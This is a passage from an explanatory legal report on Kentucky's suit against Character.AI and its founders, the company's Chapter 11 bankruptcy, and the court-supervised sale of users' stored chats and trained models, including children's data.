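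In paragraphs 39 to 44, the state alleges that Shazeer and De Freitas wrote core parts of the model, raised money for a national launch, and released a product they knew minors would use. It says Shazeer also controlled the company's "data-collection practices", which is the most direct link between either founder and the privacy claims. It does not allege that either man visited Kentucky or dealt personally with anyone there. In paragraph 43, which concerns De Freitas, the state attributes the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions", apparently because its lawyers copied a sentence from an earlier paragraph.

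The founders can argue that Kentucky is relying on the company's customers in the state, rather than the founders' own contacts there, to bring them into its courts. The Supreme Court held in *Calder v. Jones* (1984) that judges must assess each employee's own contacts with a state. In 2011, four justices said that aiming a product at the United States as a whole does not count as aiming it at a particular state, although the court had no majority on that point.

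The state's best answer also comes from *Calder*, where the court allowed California to hear a case against two journalists from Florida. They were responsible for an article they had personally written and edited, even though they were employees. Kentucky can similarly argue that the founders personally built and released the product. But the journalists had targeted a particular woman they knew lived in California, while Shazeer and De Freitas released an app to everyone.

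The state also alleges, "upon information and belief", that all three defendants were a single enterprise. If it could prove that the founders and the company were not really separate, the company's Kentucky dealings would count as the founders' own. The public complaint gives no supporting facts, such as mixed bank accounts. The founders also contested jurisdiction in *Garcia*, and Conway let the mother gather evidence on the issue before ruling. Judge Shepherd could do the same.

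Based on the public allegations, the founders have a better chance than the company of getting the claims against them dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. Texas's data claims against Allstate failed in the trial court for that reason. Kentucky could still sue the two men in California after such a dismissal.

### Does the push against state AI laws reach a privacy statute?

On 11 December 2025, four weeks before Kentucky sued, President Trump signed an executive order against "onerous" state AI laws. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify them. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke observed that Kentucky's suit shows how hard it is to define a "state AI law", because the state relies on statutes not written specifically for AI.

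The Data Protection Act applies to a supermarket's loyalty scheme as well as to a chatbot, so on an ordinary reading it is not an AI law. Federal lawyers could still argue that Kentucky regulates AI development when it uses the Act to restrict training. But a president cannot cancel a state statute by executive order. To block the statute, a court would have to find that it conflicted with the Constitution or with a valid federal law or regulation.

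In the order, Trump asked advisers to draft legislation that would override conflicting state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding otherwise lawful child-safety protections. Kentucky could reasonably argue that a parental-consent rule is one of those protections. The order is among the obstacles least likely to stop the case.

### Why Character.AI filed for bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 in the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware (No. 26-11603). Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells its business under court supervision. Judge Brendan Shannon presides, as Jones notes. Shazeer and De Freitas did not file with the company.

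Character.AI's chief executive blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it also cited possible liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators.

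Figures from the chief executive, Colin Adams, suggest that lawsuits were not the main cause. According to 404 Media's account of his declaration, which Bot Mutiny summarised, the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It was still losing $8–9 million a month in August 2026. Kentucky's suit probably made the company harder to finance or sell, but the app had never covered its costs.

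Adams also wrote that the company had saved money by "post-training open-weight models" instead of developing its own from scratch. Others can download and adapt an open-weight model, and post-training includes fine-tuning. The statement supports Kentucky's allegation that the company fine-tuned models, but it does not show that the company used children's chats to do it.

### What the automatic stay stops

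The automatic stay began when the company filed for bankruptcy. It halts most lawsuits and collection efforts against the company, so that creditors do not race each other for its money. It would normally halt a family's claim for damages.

Kentucky could rely on an exception in section 362(b)(4) of the Bankruptcy Code, which lets a government continue a suit that enforces its "police and regulatory power". Judges ask whether the government is mainly trying to protect public health, safety or welfare, or to improve its own financial position. Suits to protect consumers from deception usually qualify, and Kentucky says it sued to protect children across the state. The exception covers enforcing a court order, but not collecting a money judgment.

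| What Kentucky wants from the company | Can Judge Shepherd grant it during the bankruptcy? | Can Kentucky enforce it immediately? |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration that the conduct is unlawful | Yes | It needs no enforcement |
| An injunction | Usually yes | Usually yes |
| Civil penalties | He can usually fix the amount | No, it must seek payment through the bankruptcy |
| Restitution or surrender of profits | Probably, though the company has more room to object | No, it must seek payment through the bankruptcy |

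A state can enforce an injunction against a bankrupt company even if obeying it costs money, as long as the order isn't a money judgment. In *Penn Terra v. Department of Environmental Resources* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware let Pennsylvania make a bankrupt mining company repair damaged land. An order for Character.AI to obtain parents' consent or delete children's messages would likewise cost money to obey without being a money judgment.

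Restitution is less certain because the money might go to individual subscribers. In 2001, the appeals court that covers Kentucky held that the exception did not apply to a federal labour case that mainly served workers' private claims for unpaid wages. Character.AI could cite that decision against restitution, but would have difficulty applying it to an order protecting children in general.

Fixing a penalty could still be worthwhile, because Kentucky could then claim a share of whatever the company has left. Governments have at least 180 days from the start of a bankruptcy to file such claims, which gives Kentucky until 10 April 2027. Kentucky would probably not recover much. The winning bids total about $44.7 million, excluding non-cash items, based on figures in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026). That is less than the company's stated debts, even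 before it pays its bankruptcy lawyers.

Count III should be affected least, because it asks for no money. The main practical danger is that an injunction could come too late. According to Faisal, a hearing on the sale is due on 7 and 8 December, after an earlier plan for 3 and 4 December. If the company sells the app before Judge Shepherd rules, he may be able to restrain only a company that no longer runs it. The company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if it found no suitable buyer, which would leave no future conversations to regulate.

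The company could ask for more protection than the stay provides. A bankruptcy judge can issue an injunction against lawsuits that threaten the bankruptcy. In 2019, a New York judge used this power to pause states' suits against the opioid maker Purdue Pharma and its owners, the Sackler family. Character.AI would have to persuade Judge Shannon that Kentucky's suit was disruptive enough to justify an injunction. There is no public sign that it has tried.

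### Can the case continue against the founders?

The automatic stay normally protects only the company that filed for bankruptcy. Kentucky can therefore continue its case against Shazeer and De Freitas, and collect any penalty from them personally, without waiting for Judge Shannon to rule.

Courts sometimes extend a bankruptcy stay to a company's directors when a judgment against them would effectively be a judgment against the company. This could happen if Character.AI had agreed to cover any judgment against its founders, as companies often do for senior executives. But the extended stay would still have an exception for regulatory suits, so the founders would probably need a separate injunction like the one that protected the Sacklers, Purdue Pharma's owners, and it would be temporary. In 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a Purdue bankruptcy plan that would have permanently shielded the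 family from opioid claims without the claimants' consent.

Kentucky has reason to pursue the founders mainly under Counts I and II, because both men left the company before the Data Protection Act took effect. They may be better able to pay penalties than the company. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that Google had paid $2.7 billion in the deal that brought them back, and that Shazeer had made hundreds of millions of dollars from it. Kentucky would first have to show that a court in Frankfort has jurisdiction over them.

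## What happens to the stored conversations if the company is sold?

On 7 and 8 December 2026, Judge Shannon is due to consider whether Character.AI can sell its app, along with most adults' conversations, to an investment firm's new subsidiary. The company says it will exclude the accounts of users under 18 from the sale. Some children's chats could still reach the buyer, because children who claimed to be adults have adult accounts. The buyer would also get AI models that may have been trained on children's conversations.

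### Why the chats are worth money

A bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors from what it owns, and Character.AI's accounts are worth more with the conversations in them. A character is much less attractive to a user once two years of their chats are gone, so a buyer that wants to keep subscribers needs their chat history.

A buyer might also use the conversations to train models or choose advertisements. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assets for sale include the company's accounts with advertising networks. Other companies will pay for private records as training material. Smalley reports that Google offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data to use in training.

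The conversations may not sell for much. The winning bid includes $24.7 million in cash for the platform, the models and 21 million accounts, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The cash comes to less than $1.20 an account, and it also covers the brand and the software.

Creditors and users have opposing interests in such a sale. Brook Gotberg, a law professor, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that selling data in breach of a privacy policy can bring creditors the most money, but only by sacrificing consumers' privacy. She said both groups have claims against the company, with equal legal priority.

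### What 40 attorneys general asked for

On 14 October, two days after the company filed for bankruptcy, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the Delaware court. Kentucky signed it, according to the Illinois Attorney General. In the notice, the states reserved their right to object later but did not ask the judge to block a sale.

Bot Mutiny reports that the attorneys general listed account details, the contents of chats and audio calls, records of users' behaviour, device identifiers and subscribers' payment information. They argued that removing names would not always make a chat anonymous. They also thought the company had probably classified many children as adults, because it had no adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025.

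They set nine conditions for a buyer. Two would directly limit what happens to old conversations. All users should get a chance to delete their data before a sale, and the buyer should not train models on chats "beyond the uses to which consumers and parents validly consented". The buyer would also need a privacy programme and advertising opt-outs that work across devices. The other conditions cover age assurance, limits on minors' open-ended chats, help for users in crisis, characters that pose as professionals, and misleading claims.

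The attorneys general called the ban on open-ended chat for minors "voluntary" and worried that a buyer could reverse it. A buyer would have a commercial reason to do so, because the ban keeps out many potential users. Kentucky's Data Protection Act would not prevent the buyer from reopening chat to a fifteen-year-old.

The template contract that the company filed on 5 November included none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Judge Shannon had already indicated on 30 October that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules. The states could still ask him to impose privacy terms when he decided whether to approve a sale.

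### The bankruptcy rules on personal information

Under section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a company needs the judge's approval to sell assets outside its ordinary business. Congress added a special rule for personal information in 2005. It applies if the company's privacy policy, on the day it files for bankruptcy, prohibits transferring such information to outsiders. The company can then sell the information in only two situations:

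- The sale is consistent with the policy.
- An official has appointed a consumer privacy ombudsman, and the judge approves the sale after a hearing. The judge must consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws.

The ombudsman is an independent adviser who can examine the policy, the likely effects on users' privacy, and ways to reduce the harm. The judge does not have to follow the advice. Law professor Christopher Bradley points out that the ombudsman rule covers only some bankruptcies. A company that has always reserved the right to transfer its users' data may fall outside it.

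According to the US Trustee, Character.AI's disputed privacy policy permits transfers if the business is sold. But in the same policy, the company told users that it does not sell personal information, as the attorneys general noted in a press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The company can argue that this general promise allows a specific exception for selling the whole business, but a user could fairly read the promise as covering that kind of sale too.

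The company last updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was looking for a buyer. Because the special rule depends on the policy in force on the filing date, an earlier, stricter promise might not trigger it. The US Trustee therefore asked the company to disclose previous versions and explain how it told users about the changes. If the company added the transfer clause only in July, a girl who stopped using the app in 2024 never had a chance to consider it.

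The Bankruptcy Code also defines personal information more narrowly than Kentucky does. It covers names, email addresses and similar details, but it covers other information about an identified person only if disclosing it would lead to someone contacting or identifying that person. The Louisville girl's email address qualifies, but the company could argue that her message about her parents' divorce does not. The states' point that people identify themselves in long conversations helps answer that argument.

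The cryptocurrency lender Celsius made an argument much like Character.AI's after it filed for bankruptcy in 2022. It wanted to sell data on about 600,000 customers and said it needed no ombudsman because the sale would comply with its privacy policy, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* article.

At the October hearing, Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats*. By 18 November he had ordered the appointment, and the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data-privacy specialist. Her review covers accounts, chats and AI-related assets, according to *Keeping Kids Safe*, an Oregon Department of Justice announcement (Nguyen, 2026). She can therefore advise on the models too. No report from her had become public by early December.

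### What happened to 23andMe's data

The closest precedent is the 2025 bankruptcy of 23andMe, which sold home DNA tests. According to the law firm White and Williams, the company planned to sell nearly all its assets and said in court filings that it would not seek an ombudsman. Foley Hoag's *23andMe Bankruptcy Update* (2025) reports that the US Trustee and Texas asked for one, while the company proposed a "customer data representative" with less oversight.

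The court appointed the law professor Neil Richards as ombudsman. His report ran to more than 200 pages, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. Richards questioned whether customers had really agreed to a sale, and favoured asking them for separate, affirmative consent.

Several states also wanted each customer's "express informed consent" before the company sold genetic data. 23andMe replied that asking 13 million people was unwarranted and impractical, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Some of the states then agreed not to oppose the winning bidder, TTAM Research Institute, if it accepted safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data. The court approved the sale without requiring every customer's consent, and the sale closed on 14 July 2025.

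The 23andMe decision helps Character.AI on consent, since the court let millions of people's data move to a new owner without asking each of them. But 23andMe's founder, Anne Wojcicki, controlled the buyer, which accepted continuing duties to customers. The contract Character.AI signed in November contained no comparable duties. Judge Shannon could follow that decision and still require Character.AI's buyer to accept similar duties.

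### The bidders and the contract

Character.AI is selling its assets in two parts. Disney bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent licence to some of the company's technology. The licence covers training and safety code but not user data or finished models, according to Faisal. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Disney also plans to hire most of the company's staff.

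The conversations belong to the other part. On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. The bidder had been registered in Delaware the day before. Character.AI asked to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. Judge Shannon approved the opening bid on condition that the company name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

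In the contract signed on 16 November, Character.AI made statements to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors that expire when the sale closes, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026). The contract also calls for a court order that lets the chats move without anyone's further consent, protects the buyer from claims over past conversations, and imposes no duties on the buyer beyond those it has accepted. The contract does not commit the buyer to any privacy or safety rules after the sale.

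Four days later, 42 attorneys general objected, including Kentucky's, according to Giella. They argued that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that users wrote as minors or that contain sensitive data. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the records for sale also included location-related data and risk scores that the company had assigned to users it flagged. A buyer could learn from a risk score that the company had worried about a user, even without reading the user's chats.

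Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. If its purchase falls through, the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the app for $22.5 million in cash plus other consideration. The company expects to close both sales around 31 December. By early December, Judge Shannon had not publicly ruled on whether the conversations could go to the buyer.

### Which children's chats would the buyer get?

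In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company said it would not transfer under-18 accounts "or their associated data". It also said it was not selling user data to "a data buyer", because Smirks and Pangs would keep running the app and users would keep their chat histories.

This is a large concession, covering about one in ten US accounts. But the states had asked the court to protect chats based on how old the user was when writing them, while the company's promise refers to the accounts of "under-18 users". The table shows how much that difference could matter, assuming the company goes by the age on the account when the sale closes.

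| User | Would the chats go to the buyer? | Would the states' request cover them? |
|---|---|---|
| An 11-year-old who gave her real birthdate | No | Yes |
| An 11-year-old who claimed to be 19 | Probably, unless the company has since identified her as a minor | Yes, but someone would have to identify her |
| A 19-year-old who wrote the chats at 15 | Probably | Yes |
| An adult who described a diagnosis | Yes | Yes, as sensitive data |

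The company could narrow the gap by using its age-estimation model to find children with adult accounts. The model would make mistakes, but wrongly holding back some adults' chats would do less harm than handing over a child's. The company could also separate messages that today's adults wrote before they turned 18, which would be fairly simple using declared birthdates.

### What Kentucky's law would require of the buyer

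Kentucky's Data Protection Act does not treat the transfer of stored conversations as a sale if it is part of a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy in which the recipient takes control of all or part of the company's assets. The exception does not require the recipient to keep running the app, so a company that wanted only the chat logs might argue that it qualifies.

Kentuckians therefore cannot keep their chats from Smirks and Pangs by opting out of sales of their personal data. They can ask Character.AI to delete the chats, but if they asked on the day Character.AI announced the winning bidder, the sale could close before the 45-day wait ended. They might then have to ask the new owner.

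The exclusion weakens the claim that state law bars the sale, at least under Kentucky's Act. But it only narrows the definition of "sale". Disclosing personal data still counts as processing, and the company must process a known child's data as COPPA requires. If Kentucky is right that the company never got parents' consent, the buyer would have no consent to take over.

After the sale, the buyer would be the controller. It would probably also meet the Act's size threshold, because Kentucky would still have an estimated 250,000 or so accounts without the under-18 ones. If so, it would owe users the same duties as Character.AI does. For example, it would need their consent to sell their chats to an advertiser if doing so was incompatible with the disclosed purposes.

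Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that the existing privacy policy would bind a buyer, but that the buyer could change its practices if users agreed, perhaps in return for incentives. In Kentucky, users aged 13 to 17 could agree without a parent's consent.

As the buyer, Smirks and Pangs would have a weaker excuse than Character.AI for holding sensitive chats from before 2026. Character.AI can say it collected them before the Act took effect, but Smirks and Pangs would acquire them almost a year afterwards. It would also start using them after 1 June 2026, so it would probably have to write an impact assessment.

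A child who gave a false birthdate could still go unprotected. Suppose the Louisville girl claimed to be 19, and a Character.AI employee later learned her real age from her mother's email to the help centre. The buyer might get the girl's account but not the email, or get both and never connect them, and then argue that it did not know she was a child. Judge Shannon could reduce this risk by making Character.AI search its support records before transferring any accounts.

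The court order the buyer wants would protect it from claims over old conversations, but should not excuse its own later violations of Kentucky law. To enforce the Data Protection Act against the buyer, Coleman would have to give it a separate 30-day notice and either add it to the Franklin Circuit Court case or file a new one.

### Who could order deletion?

Holding children's chats back from the sale would leave them with Character Technologies, which would no longer have an app to run or subscription revenue to pay for secure storage. The company did not say in its auction announcement what it would do with them.

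Judge Shannon could refuse to approve the sale unless the company deleted certain data, though the buyer might then withdraw. Judge Shepherd could include deletion in the injunction Kentucky wants if the state proved the company had collected the chats unlawfully. The Federal Trade Commission could seek deletion under COPPA, as could a state attorney general in federal court.

An early bankruptcy case shows that this can work. In 2000, the commission sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it. The commission also alleged that Toysmart had collected children's details through a trivia contest without their parents' consent, and Toysmart agreed to delete those details. A Disney subsidiary that owned most of the shop later paid $50,000 to have the whole list destroyed.

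Deleting the chats immediately could harm the children it is meant to protect, because the chats are evidence for Kentucky's case and for families' lawsuits. A judge could order the company to give a sealed copy to an independent custodian, ban every other use, and set a date after the cases end for destroying it.

Deleting the chat logs would not delete the models trained on them. In their November objection, the states therefore asked Judge Shannon to exclude both certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, according to Jones. They cited settlements in which the Federal Trade Commission had required companies to destroy models, including one with WW International over a weight-loss app. Under another, from 2021, the photo app Everalbum had to destroy facial-recognition models built from users' pictures. The commission obtained a similar order in 2023 against Edmodo, an education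 platform that had collected children's data without proper consent.

All three companies settled, so none of these cases shows that a judge would order the same over a company's objection. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, has also listed deleting a model as a possible remedy for unlawful training.

Kentucky would first have to show that children's chats were used to train a particular model. Jones reports that Character.AI says on a help page that it trains its models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. This is the best public evidence for the state's training allegation, far stronger than anything in the public complaint, but it does not show that the company used chats from children under 13.

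Character.AI also told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. If those records are accurate, the ombudsman could use them to identify which models were trained on data from minors' accounts, and the judge would not have to choose between selling every model and destroying every model.

Destroying a model might also be a smaller loss for the buyer than it sounds, because Character.AI adapted open-weight models instead of building all its own. For those models, the buyer could discard the version trained on children's chats, download the original again and fine-tune it on permitted conversations.
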